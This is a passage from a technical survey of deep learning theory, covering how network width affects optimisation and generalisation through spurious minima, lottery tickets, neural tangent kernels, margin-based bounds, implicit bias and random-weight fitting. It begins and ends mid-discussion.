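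They then give the model p random features, as in Belkin and colleagues' double descent experiment, and train only the output weights. Both errors can now be low at once, and the achievable combinations improve as p grows. The model can recall the facts perfectly only if p is large enough relative to d. The improvement comes from the nonlinear activation. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so only the linear part of the features carries over from one input to another. The nonlinear part lets the model store a fact by changing its output at one training input with almost no effect elsewhere.

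The nonlinear part also acts as a built-in ridge penalty. Let μ₁² be the strength of the linear part of the activation and μ² that of the nonlinear part. With squared-error loss and infinitely many features, the best penalty λ satisfies

λ + μ² = μ₁²·(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1),

provided that this gives a positive λ. If μ² alone equals the right-hand side, the best λ is zero, and the model recalls every fact while predicting the rule as well as any such model can. For ε = 10%, this needs μ² to be about 0.94 times μ₁². For ReLU it is only 0.36 times, so a ReLU model with squared error learns the rule slightly better with a positive penalty, which makes it forget some facts. With about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the lowest possible error on the rule is 20.1% for any method and 20.8% for these models with squared-error loss.

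The theory covers only fixed features, and their error on the rule falls no faster than √(d/N) with squared-error loss, whereas the best possible method reaches d/N. It is an open question whether a network that learns its features could reach the faster rate and still store the facts. Farné and colleagues also built an image version from CIFAR10, in which the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were pictures of cars with random labels. Fixed kernels showed a similar trade-off, but deeper networks that learned their own features reduced it substantially, recalling the facts while generalising better.

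In both examples, the computed solution is the true minimiser of the training loss, so restarting from different random weights or training for longer would not improve a model that is too small.

### Getting stuck at the teacher's width

Gradient descent can also miss the best solution when that solution has the lowest loss. Safran and Shamir (2017) studied this with unlimited data in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. The inputs are Gaussian, and a "teacher" network of W0 ReLU neurons generates the targets. A "student" network of width W is trained to minimise the expected squared error over the input distribution, and this error has an exact formula. Neither network has thresholds, every output weight is 1, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. A student as wide as its teacher can copy it exactly and reach zero loss.

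A spurious local minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20. The share of runs that ended at a spurious local minimum was:

| Teacher width W0 | Student as wide | One extra neuron | Two or more extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
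| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none |

When the teacher and student both had 20 neurons, 94% of runs failed. One extra neuron is not enough for larger teachers, since nearly half of the runs failed with 19 teacher neurons and 20 student neurons. This pattern suggests that even larger teachers will need more than two extra neurons, but the experiments don't go far enough to show how many.

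Safran and Shamir prove that the simulations ended near true local minima. At each endpoint, a computer verified with exact arithmetic that the slope of the loss was almost zero, that the loss curved upwards in every direction, and that the curvature could not change quickly nearby. Together these facts imply that a local minimum lies within a tiny distance of the endpoint, and the loss there is clearly above zero. Safran and Shamir also prove that the result extends to inputs of any higher dimension, and to nearly all randomly chosen teachers when the dimension is high enough.

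In a stuck student of width 6, five neurons nearly match five of the teacher's. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a weight of −0.60 along that neuron's direction, and the other five each lean towards that direction by about 0.31 to compensate. In the one failed run with eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons, seven student neurons found a match and both spare ones pointed away from the last teacher neuron. This suggests that extra neurons help because the student gets stuck only if every spare neuron points away from the unmatched teacher neuron. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds the same structure more generally. It sorts the local minima of such students into families by how many student neurons point opposite to teacher neurons, and each family has its own level of loss.

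Spurious minima explain why a narrow student fails to copy its teacher exactly, but in this experiment a stuck student still predicts well. With a teacher of width 6, the stuck student has a loss of 0.025, while always predicting the average target would give a loss of about 1.02. The student therefore accounts for about 98% of the variation in the targets. With a teacher of width 20, it accounts for about 99%.

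Safran and Shamir conjectured that enough extra neurons might remove the bad minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) shows that this is not true in general, by constructing a target for which plain ReLU networks with positive output weights have a bad local minimum at every width from three upwards. The construction starts with a bad minimum at width three and splits one neuron into several copies that point the same way and share its output weight. At this particular point, the result is still a local minimum however many copies are made. Random starts may almost never lead to such a point, so the result is compatible with the experiments, in which gradient descent rarely reached bad minima in wider networks.

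### Hard at the smallest width, easy at the largest

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) compares very narrow and very wide networks. For small, narrow networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, finding the weights that best fit a training set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even getting close to the best fit is computationally infeasible in the worst case.

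In the worst case, training a larger network on the same data does not solve the problem either. Under standard assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory, there are tasks that a small two-layer network solves perfectly but that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict well, even if it may return a larger network or another kind of model. The same holds for ReLU networks unless their weights are small. For sigmoid neurons (which have a smooth, S-shaped activation), Livni and colleagues prove that learning takes polynomial time if the total size of each neuron's input weights stays below a constant L, but the exponent of d in the running time is already about 55 for L = 3. Width can therefore help only on tasks that are easier than these worst cases, and whether a given task is easier has to be tested empirically.

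Training becomes easy when the last hidden layer has at least N neurons, where N is the number of training examples. If the hidden weights are random, the layer's outputs on the training inputs are almost always linearly independent, so some choice of output weights fits any N targets exactly. Training only the output weights is a convex problem, and its solution is a global minimum of the training loss for the whole network. Livni and colleagues warned that networks this large "will overfit in any reasonable scenario". Belkin and colleagues' random-feature experiment contradicts this warning, because it used the same method with minimum-norm output weights, and test error fell again as the number of features grew past N.

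Livni and colleagues also tested widths in between. They generated random inputs with 150 coordinates, labelled them with a random two-layer ReLU network of 60 hidden neurons, and trained networks of 60, 120, 240 and 480 neurons on them. SGD converged much faster in the networks with more than 60 neurons. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) gives theoretical support for this, showing that the training loss is more likely to have a favourable geometry as a network grows beyond the size it needs. Later work proved that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of the training loss in sufficiently wide networks.

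### Sparse parities and lucky neurons

The sparse parity problem shows a different benefit of width. Each input is a list of d random signs, and the label is the product of k of them, at positions unknown to the learner. For k = 3, let s be the sum of the three relevant signs, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The label alternates between −1 and +1 along these values, and three neurons reproduce it exactly:

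−1 + σ(s + 3) − 2σ(s + 1) + 2σ(s − 1).

The solution is simple to represent but hard to find. No single sign or pair of signs is correlated with the label, so finding one or two of the right positions does not help a learner predict it. With d = 50 there are 19,600 possible triples. A neuron connected to all 50 inputs receives only a weak signal about which three matter, and in a small training set random fluctuations hide it.

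Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied how width changes this. In their sparse starting scheme, each neuron begins with non-zero weights on only a few randomly chosen inputs. If a neuron starts with 10 of the 50 inputs, the chance that these include all three relevant ones is

(10 × 9 × 8) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.6%.

A lucky neuron has far fewer irrelevant inputs to rule out, so it needs fewer examples to find the relevant inputs. The chance that at least one neuron is lucky is 6% with 10 neurons, 46% with 100, and 99.8% with 1,000. Widening the network is like running more small random searches at once. In their experiments, wider networks and sparse initialization both reduced the number of examples needed.

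Edelman and colleagues also prove a limit on gradient-based training. Learning succeeds only with a large enough network, enough data, enough training steps or enough random restarts, and more of one can make up for less of another. A narrow network may therefore still learn the task, but it needs more data, steps or restarts. The argument depends on the task having a few relevant inputs among many. If every neuron received a usable signal from the start, extra neurons or restarts would help much less.

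### Lottery tickets

If wide networks succeed because they contain a few well-placed neurons or connections, a small network with only those parts should also succeed. Frankle and Carbin (2018) tested this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original starting values and trained again, repeating this until few weights were left. On MNIST and CIFAR10, subnetworks with 10–20% of the original weights, or fewer, matched the accuracy of the full network. When the same subnetworks started from new random weights, they learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin called the successful combinations of connections and starting weights "winning tickets".

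Johannsen repeated the procedure in 2026 and found that subnetworks with 10% of the weights came within 1.15 percentage points of the full model's accuracy after retraining from their original starting values. So most of the weights are unnecessary in the final network, at least on small image tasks. However, the procedure finds these subnetworks only by training the full network first, so it does not show how to train a small network from scratch. The subnetworks are also not narrow in the usual sense, since they can keep most of the neurons and lose only connections between them.

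Later work weakened the claim about starting weights. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Zhuang Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that with a well-chosen learning rate, the original starting weights gave no advantage over new random ones. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) found that in larger networks, resetting the remaining connections to their starting weights often failed, but resetting them to their weights after a short period of training worked. In networks of that size, the full network seems to be needed for early training as well as for finding which connections to keep.

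## How wide must a network be for gradient descent to fit the data and generalise?

In Safran and Shamir's experiments, gradient descent often got stuck in narrow networks and rarely in slightly wider ones. Proofs show that in very wide networks, gradient descent from a random start almost always reaches zero training loss. These proofs approximate the network as a linear model with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. A wide enough network fits any labels, but it generalises only if the labels suit the kernel. The width that makes the linear approximation accurate also stops the network from learning new features.

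### A wide network as a linear model

Take a two-layer ReLU network whose output is divided by √W:

f(x) = (1/√W) · (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_W σ(w_W·x)).

The output weights a are random signs that stay fixed, the input weight vectors w start as random Gaussian vectors, and gradient descent changes only the w's. As long as they move little, the output is close to its linear approximation at the start,

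f(x) ≈ (starting output) + Σ (derivative of f(x) with respect to w_r) · (change in w_r).

This expression is linear in the weights, though not in x. Its features are the derivatives, which for neuron r equal a_r·x/√W if the neuron is active on x (w_r·x > 0) and zero otherwise. Fitting a linear model by least squares is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes replacing a non-convex problem with a convex one as the basic idea of the theory.

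The kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are in this linear model. It is the inner product of their feature vectors, which equals x·x′ times the share of neurons active on both inputs. For inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, this share tends to (π − θ)/2π as W grows, so the kernel tends to the fixed value cos θ·(π − θ)/2π.

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, follow the network's training errors and not its weights. Let eᵢ be the label of example i minus the network's current output on it. With squared-error loss and very small steps, the chain rule gives

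rate of change of eᵢ = −(Kᵢ₁e₁ + Kᵢ₂e₂ + … + K_iN e_N).

A correction to one example therefore also changes the error on every example that the kernel counts as similar.

Gradient descent fits labels faster when inputs with a large kernel value between them have similar labels. For example, if two training inputs are 10 degrees apart, the kernel matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.465 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.965 and 0.035. Suppose the network starts with zero output. If the two labels are equal, both errors shrink like e^(−0.965t) and fall to 1% of their starting size by t = 4.8. If the labels are opposite, the errors shrink like e^(−0.035t) and take until t = 132 to fall that far.

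The slowest part of the training error shrinks at a rate set by λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If λ₀ is positive, the error on every training example goes to zero exponentially. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive in the infinite-width limit whenever no two training inputs are parallel, which is true of most real datasets.

Once a linear model that started with zero output has fitted every label, it is a weighted sum of the N functions K(x₁, x), …, K(x_N, x). The fitted model is the minimum-norm solution from the earlier regression example, with the network's derivatives as the features.

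### Why the weights barely move

The argument so far assumes that the kernel stays the same during training. In a ReLU network, the kernel depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. A neuron can switch on or off for an input only if its weights move further than their starting distance from the switching point. If no neuron's weights move by more than a small distance r, at most a fraction of about 0.8r of the neurons can switch for any one input, because the starting weights are Gaussian.

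Du and colleagues then show that wide networks do keep r small. Each neuron's contribution to the output carries a factor 1/√W, and so does the slope that drives its weights. Adding up the movement over the whole of training, while the errors shrink exponentially, gives

distance moved by any neuron ≤ √N · (length of the starting error vector) / (√W·λ₀).

The kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 if this distance is below a constant times δλ₀/N², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The starting error vector has a length of about √(N/δ) or less. Solving for the width gives

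W of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

For the 60,000 images of MNIST, the factor N⁶ alone is 4.7 × 10²⁸. Du and colleagues say that they used only the simplest probability inequalities and that sharper tools should lower the required width. The same width, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough when gradient descent trains both layers.

They tested the mechanism on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions. Wider networks fitted the data faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and the neuron that moved furthest moved less. The labels were random numbers unrelated to the inputs, so no method could have predicted new ones. The theorem guarantees zero training loss whatever the labels are, so it cannot by itself guarantee anything about test accuracy.

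### From powers of N to logarithms

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extended the analysis to deep networks, again with a width polynomial in N. Later proofs for two-layer networks lowered the exponent of N. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's proof requires the square root of the number of parameters to exceed the number of examples. For MNIST, that means more than 3.6 billion parameters, or about 4.6 million neurons.

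These results use squared-error loss, which requires the network to match every label exactly, including the parts of the labels that the kernel learns most slowly. Classification requires only that each output have the correct sign. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) used this difference in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* to replace the power of N in the required width with a logarithm.

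Their condition is that some linear classifier on the infinitely wide network's features gets every example right by at least γ, the kernel margin. For inputs of length 1, γ is at most 1/2. With cross-entropy, the training loss falls below ε once the margins are roughly ln(1/ε), so the weights need to travel only a distance of order ln(1/ε)/γ in a direction that already works for all examples at once. N enters mainly because the random starting outputs, the largest of which grows like √(ln N), have to be overcome first. The width they require is

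W ≥ 65,536 · (√(2 ln(4N/δ)) + ln(4/ε))² / γ⁸.

With N = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula requires 8.7 million/γ⁸ neurons. Using a hundred times as many examples raises this by only 14%. But dividing by the eighth power of the margin makes the required width very large. Even at γ = 1/2, the largest possible value, it is 2.2 billion neurons.

The margin also gives what Du and colleagues' theorem lacks, a bound on test error. Apart from small terms, the bound is

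16 · (√(2 ln(4N/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / (γ²√N).

The bound holds because the neurons stay so close to their starting points that gradient descent can reach only a small set of functions, whatever the width. For a training set the size of MNIST, the bound is at least 3 for any γ, so it is vacuous. With γ = 1/2, the bound falls to 0.05 only at about 270 million examples.

The margin depends on the labels, unlike VC dimension. Ji and Telgarsky prove that if random labels replace the true ones, the margin is at most 1/√(20N) with probability 0.9. The factor 1/γ⁸ is then at least 160,000·N⁴, so the logarithmic width bound holds only when the labels are strongly related to the inputs. If a linear classifier separates the data with margin γ₀, the kernel margin is at least γ₀/2.

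In this kind of proof, the required width must depend to some extent on the margin. Ji and Telgarsky use the task from Wei and colleagues in which two of the d coordinates determine the label and the rest are random signs. The margin is at least 1/(60d). If the network has at most √(d − 2)/4 neurons, then with probability 1/2 its starting features cannot correctly separate four of the inputs. A network this narrow might still learn the task by changing its features, but this analysis does not cover that case.

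### Faster rates and deeper networks

A bound proportional to 1/√N improves slowly, since halving it takes four times the data. For data with a kernel margin, the best possible dependence is 1/(Nγ²) up to logarithms, and recent work has reached it for deep ReLU networks. Li, Lei and colleagues, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, compare their result with earlier ones. In the table, L is the number of layers, and constants and logarithms are left out:

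| Network | Sufficient width | Bound on the generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU (Ji and Telgarsky) | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√N) |
| Two-layer ReLU, 2026 | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²N) |
| Deep ReLU, 2021 | L²²/γ⁸ | e^O(L)·√(W/N)/γ |
| Deep, smooth activation, 2025 | 1/γ^(6L+4) | e^O(L)/(γ²N) |
| Deep ReLU (Li and colleagues) | L¹⁶d/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²N) |

The 2021 bound for deep networks grows with width, as the classical bounds do. Li and colleagues remove this dependence on width by measuring only how far training moves the weights from their initial values. They also use the fact, which they prove, that near those values a deep network's output changes by at most order L² times the change in the weights.

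The improvement from 1/√N to 1/N comes from the small training loss. In the inequality that Li and colleagues use, the gap between training and test loss is roughly √(training loss) times the Rademacher complexity, plus the square of the complexity. If the complexity is 0.01 and the training loss is negligible, the gap is of order 0.0001. A general bound, which must also cover large training losses, gives 0.01.

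The depth factors are still large. With five layers, L⁶ multiplies the error bound by 15,625 and L¹⁶ multiplies the width by about 1.5 × 10¹¹.

Li and colleagues tested the predicted scaling on the same two-coordinate task, where the bound is of order d²/N. They trained two-layer networks of 128 neurons for 500 steps and found a test error of about 0.15·d²/N, whether they varied N with d = 6 or varied d with N = 64. This is modest support for the prediction, because there are only 64 different inputs when d = 6, and the networks are far outside the range that the theorem covers. The width it requires for the proven margin would include a factor of about 3 × 10²⁰.

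Regression has no margin, and noisy measurements mean that the best predictor does not fit the training set. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, prove that deep ReLU networks can match the best rate for kernel methods,

excess error of order N^(−2a/(2a+b)).

The number a measures how smooth the true function is relative to the kernel, and b, between 0 and 1, measures how many directions the kernel spreads its weight over. The proof does not require λ₀ to stay away from zero. λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows, so any width requirement containing 1/λ₀⁴ grows even faster with N than its power of N suggests.

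For a = 1/2 and b = 1, the excess error falls like 1/√N, and gradient descent stops after about √N steps, or 245 for N = 60,000. In theory, a width polynomial in N, d and L is enough, but the polynomial includes a factor of N^7.5, which is about 7 × 10³⁵ for this N, so the sufficient width is far greater than that of any real network.

### Can a wide trained network reach the best possible accuracy?

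A margin assumption excludes noisy labels and overlapping classes. Without that assumption, the natural goal is to reach the Bayes error, the error of the best possible classifier for the distribution. A method is consistent if, for every distribution, its error approaches the Bayes error as the training set grows.

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on cross-entropy. The inputs must be bounded, but the relation between inputs and labels can be anything. The network's predicted probabilities also approach the true ones. For example, if 70% of inputs like x have label +1, the predicted probability of +1 approaches 0.7.

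Their error bound has the same three parts as Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition. The approximation error is the error of a reference model with infinitely many fixed random features. The optimisation error falls as training continues, and the estimation error falls as N grows. The network's width keeps it close to the linear model throughout training.

How much width this takes depends on the task. To bring the excess loss down to order ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, they need:

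- a width that depends only on the size of the reference model's weights, raised to the eighth power, if that model already has a loss of at most ε;
- a width of ε^(−8) on noisy data, if the right distance at which to stop training is known in advance;
- a width of ε^(−40/3) on noisy data without that knowledge.

For ε = 0.1, the last two figures are 10⁸ and 2 × 10¹³. In the consistency theorem, width and training time both grow with N. One permitted choice is a width of about N^6.7 with √N/8 training steps. For 60,000 examples, that is about 31 steps, though each step is very large.

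This comes close to showing that a wide enough trained network approaches the best possible accuracy. But the theorem requires gradient descent to stop before the network fits the training set, so it does not describe a minimiser of the training loss over the whole hypothesis class. Ji and colleagues do not prove that stopping is necessary for neural networks, but they show that, for inputs on a line, some ways of fitting noisy labels exactly can never be consistent. Suppose 80% of labels in some interval are +1. Two neighbouring training points both have the label −1 about 4% of the time. A classifier that fits both, and does not change sign between them, is wrong about most new inputs in that gap. More data makes each of these gaps narrower, but together they still cover about 4% of the interval. In higher dimensions the outcome can be different.

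Ji and colleagues also tested whether real data suit the reference model. They froze the starting features of a wide network and trained a linear classifier on them until the paper's complexity measure reached about one half. Test error was about 0.01 for distinguishing the digits 1 and 5, and 0.08 for 3 and 5. However, handwritten digits are easy to classify, so these results don't show whether random features do well wherever neural networks do.

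### Infinite width and infinite depth

A network can fit its training data exactly and still reach the best possible accuracy in a more artificial limit. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, first let the width go to infinity, which turns the trained network into a kernel classifier, and then let the number of layers go to infinity. The inputs lie on part of a sphere of dimension d, and the networks have no thresholds.

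What the resulting classifier does depends on the activation function's average value and average slope when its input is a standard Gaussian:

| Activation | Average value | Average slope | Classifier in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.40 | 0.50 | Majority vote |
| (z² − 1)/√2 | 0 | 0 | Nearest neighbour |
| (z³ + (√6 − 3)z)/√12, for d = 2 | 0 | 0.71 | Reaches the Bayes error as N grows |

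With ReLU, each extra layer increases the kernel's similarity between different inputs. In the limit of infinite depth, a new input is equally similar to every training example, so the network gives every new input the more common training label. If two classes are equally common, its predictions are no better than guessing, although it still fits its training set.

When the activation function has an average value and slope of zero, a test point's similarity to its nearest training example is much larger than its similarity to any other, so the network copies that example's label. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the copied label disagrees with a freshly drawn label 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the best possible classifier.

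With a zero average value and a non-zero slope, the kernel becomes proportional to 1/distance^α, apart from a bounded factor. Each training example's weight then grows without limit as the new input approaches it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that α = d gives a consistent classifier. This power works because the number of training examples between distance s and 2s from the new input grows like s^d, and each has a weight of about 1/s^d, so every doubling of distance contributes about the same total weight. As N grows, more of these doublings fit inside any small neighbourhood, so nearby examples eventually outweigh distant ones, but no single example dominates.

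For d of at least 2, a cubic polynomial has the right average slope. Earlier work on regression had dismissed networks of this type because their outputs are close to zero almost everywhere, but the sign of the output can still be right.

The result matters little in practice when the input dimension d is high. The cubic and linear parts of the required activation have a coefficient of 2^(−d/4), about 10^(−59) for d = 784, so on a computer the function is the same as the quadratic that gives nearest-neighbour classification. A neighbourhood needs 2^d times as much data to span one more doubling of distance. The theorem also describes the average prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks, because it leaves out the random output that each network has before training.

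### When extra width stops feature learning

In the kernel regime, the random initialisation fixes the features that training uses, so they do not depend on the labels. This limits every kernel method, however wide the corresponding network is.

The sparse parity task, where the label is the product of k of the d input signs, shows the limits of kernel methods. With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible tasks, one for each choice of positions, and their labels are uncorrelated with each other. A kernel method trained on N examples returns a weighted sum of the N functions K(xᵢ, x). These sums span at most N dimensions, so they cannot approximate all 19,600 label functions well when N is much smaller than 19,600. Averaged over the tasks, the squared error is at least 1 − N/19,600, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Halving that error therefore takes at least 9,800 examples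 with any fixed kernel. A search through all the triples needs far fewer, because with 25 examples the expected number of wrong triples that match every label is 0.0006.

The search shows how little information the task requires, but gradient descent does not perform that search. Edelman and colleagues' wider networks with sparse starting weights needed fewer examples, but the gain depended on some neurons happening to start with favourable weights. Wei and colleagues' two-coordinate task is equivalent to the parity of two signs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. With d = 784, the penalised minimiser needs hundreds of examples and the kernel hundreds of thousands, because their requirements grow as d and d² respectively. Ji and Telgarsky prove that d² examples, up to logarithms, are also enough for the infinitely wide network's kernel, so its requirement does grow as d², up to logarithms. They also cite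 a result by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a three-layer network with skip connections reaches a much lower test error than any kernel method given the same number of examples.

Making a network wider can therefore lower its test accuracy if the extra width moves it into the kernel regime on a task whose useful features are rare. Whether the network enters that regime depends on how its weights and learning rate scale with width.

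### Scaling the weights and the learning rate

Training has to change the output of a network with W neurons by some fixed amount. If the network divides the sum of its neurons' outputs by √W, each neuron's output needs to change by only about 1/√W, because W changes of that size, each divided by √W, add up to 1. If the network instead divides the sum by W, which is called mean-field scaling, each neuron's output has to change by a fixed amount however many neurons there are.

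| Scaling of a two-layer network | Learning rate | Movement of each hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: no division, output weights start at about 1/√W | shrinks as 1/W | shrinks as 1/W^1.5 |
| Kernel: sum divided by √W | fixed | shrinks as 1/√W |
| Mean-field: sum divided by W | grows as W | fixed |

Each learning rate in the table changes the output by a fixed amount per step. Under the standard scaling, a fixed learning rate would change the output in proportion to W and make training unstable, so the rate must fall as W grows. The hidden neurons then hardly move, and the network becomes Belkin and colleagues' regression on random features. Going from 100 to 10,000 neurons reduces each neuron's movement a thousandfold under the standard scaling and tenfold under the kernel scaling, but leaves it unchanged under the mean-field scaling.

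For deeper networks, the maximal-update scaling sets the initial weight size and learning rate separately for each layer, so that the features in every layer keep changing by a fixed amount as width grows. An infinitely wide network can therefore still learn features. It behaves like a fixed kernel only under some scalings, so the result of comparing a narrow network with a wide one depends on the scaling used. Mean-field scaling allows the features to change but does not guarantee that they become useful.

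*Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* divides the output sum by g·W, where g is an adjustable strength. Setting g = 1/√W gives the kernel scaling, and a larger g makes the neurons move further. A theory of the infinitely wide limit predicts how networks with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons perform during training, though the test used only ten synthetic training examples in two classes.

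### How close are finite networks to the infinite limit?

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves that before training, a network's random outputs on a fixed set of inputs approach their infinite-width distribution at a rate of 1/√W, where W is the width, even when the starting weights are not Gaussian. The general proof allows the number of layers L to grow only like the cube root of log₂ W, which is 3 at a width of 134 million neurons. In special cases, though, the gap from the infinite-width distribution is of order L/W.

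After training, the known guarantees are much weaker. Zhou and colleagues bound the squared difference between a deep ReLU network and its infinite-width kernel predictor, but their bound shrinks only as W^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the width. The bound also grows with the fourth power of training time. The true difference may be far smaller, but the bound does not rule out that networks of ordinary width, trained for a long time, behave quite differently from their kernels.

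Finite networks can outperform fixed kernels. Deep networks that learned their features did so on Farné and colleagues' image task, and a penalised two-layer network did so on Liu, Dadi and Cevher's small medical dataset.

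## Does gradient descent matter, or would any perfect fit do?

A wide network can fit its training data in many ways, and ordinary training usually finds one that predicts well on new data. Many researchers credit gradient descent, whose implicit bias steers it towards solutions that generalise. Others think most weight settings that fit the data also generalise, so almost any method that finds a fit will find a good one. Supporters call this the volume hypothesis, because it concerns how much of the space of possible weights the good fits take up. Researchers can test the two explanations against each other by picking weights at random, without gradient descent, until the network fits the training labels.

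### Drifting towards the largest margin

Implicit bias is easiest to see in a linear classifier w·x trained with cross-entropy on data that some w classifies perfectly. The loss has no minimiser unless the weights are bounded, so gradient descent makes them grow forever. Only their direction affects the predictions.

Each step adds to w a combination of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by a factor of about e^(−margin). An example with a margin of 5 therefore counts almost 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. Doubling the length of w doubles these margins to 10 and 20, which raises the ratio to about 22,000. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest margins have much effect on the updates to w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w converges to the one with the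 largest normalised margin.

The maximum-margin classifier is the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm solution in regression (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard margin bounds explain why this classifier generalises.

The error in the direction shrinks only logarithmically as the loss falls, so it roughly halves when the loss drops from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. Soudry and colleagues use this slow convergence to explain why it can help to keep training long after the training error reaches zero, even while the loss on held-out data is rising.

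Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to deep ReLU networks without thresholds. Gradient descent on these networks approaches a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but that direction may not have the largest margin. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, showed that for two-layer networks of infinite width, the limit of training with infinitely small steps is the classifier with the largest margin that any such network can achieve. Wei and colleagues reach the same solution with a vanishing penalty. If the label depends on only a few directions in the input, this margin does not shrink as irrelevant coordinates are added. Training only the output layer gives a kernel classifier, which lacks this advantage. However, the theorem does not bound the training time, and practical training stops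 when the network has barely begun to move towards a large margin.

### Large steps and flat minima

Gradient descent has another bias, which comes from its step size and acts at ordinary training losses. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction around a minimum, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.4, a curvature of 4 gives a factor of −0.6, so each step lands closer to the minimum, while a curvature of 6 gives −1.4, so each step lands further away. Gradient descent can therefore converge only to a minimum where the largest curvature is at most 2/η, which is 5 here. In experiments, the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability.

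Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, asked when this limit is enough for good predictions from two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error. The limit caps a sum over the neurons, where each neuron contributes the product of its output weight, the length of its input weight vector and a factor that depends on the data. For inputs of length at most 1, η = 0.4 and zero training loss, the sum is at most 2 at any width. The data factor contains the square of the share of training examples on which the neuron is active, so a neuron active on 1% of the examples counts at least 2,500 times less than one active on half of them. The limit therefore barely restricts neurons that each memorise a few points.

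Whether such neurons can exist depends on where the data lie. On the surface of a sphere, a neuron can cut off a small cap that contains a single training point. Liang and colleagues construct a network of at most N neurons that fits any labels between −1 and 1 on N distinct points of the unit sphere, with a curvature of at most 1 + 3/N. Gradient descent could stay at this memorising solution with any learning rate up to almost 2. When the data lie on a few lines, a neuron's boundary crosses each line at most once, and a neuron usually covers many examples. For data spread over subspaces of dimension m, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test loss is at most of order N^(−1/(2m+4)) for every solution within the curvature limit, whatever the width. The exponent does not depend on the number of input coordinates, but the rate is slow: even for lines, halving the bound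 requires 64 times as much data.

In one set of experiments, networks of 1,000 neurons were trained on noisy labels in 50 dimensions, with noise of variance 1. When the inputs lay on a sphere, the networks fitted the noise, and their squared distance from the true function on the training points was 1.02. When the inputs lay on 20 lines, that distance was 0.07. Handwritten digits are only roughly low-dimensional, but networks still took far longer to overfit them than to overfit Gaussian inputs. The curvature limit thus explains good predictions for some data but allows memorisation for other data. The theorems do not cover cross-entropy or deeper networks.

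### Counting the weights that fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks without gradient descent. Their simplest method, guess and check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. On two-class image tasks with few examples, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. The training sets have to be tiny, because a random labelling of 16 images in two classes is right on average once in 65,536 tries, and one of 32 images once in 4.3 billion.

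Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalises if a small enough network can solve the task. Take two-layer networks without thresholds, and let every weight be one of Q values, including zero. Suppose a network of width W0 classifies the whole distribution correctly. Then a random network of width W does the same if two things happen:

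- W0 of its neurons copy the small network, which fixes d·W0 input weights and W0 output weights.
- The other W − W0 neurons have an output weight of zero. Their input weights can be anything, because these neurons have no effect.

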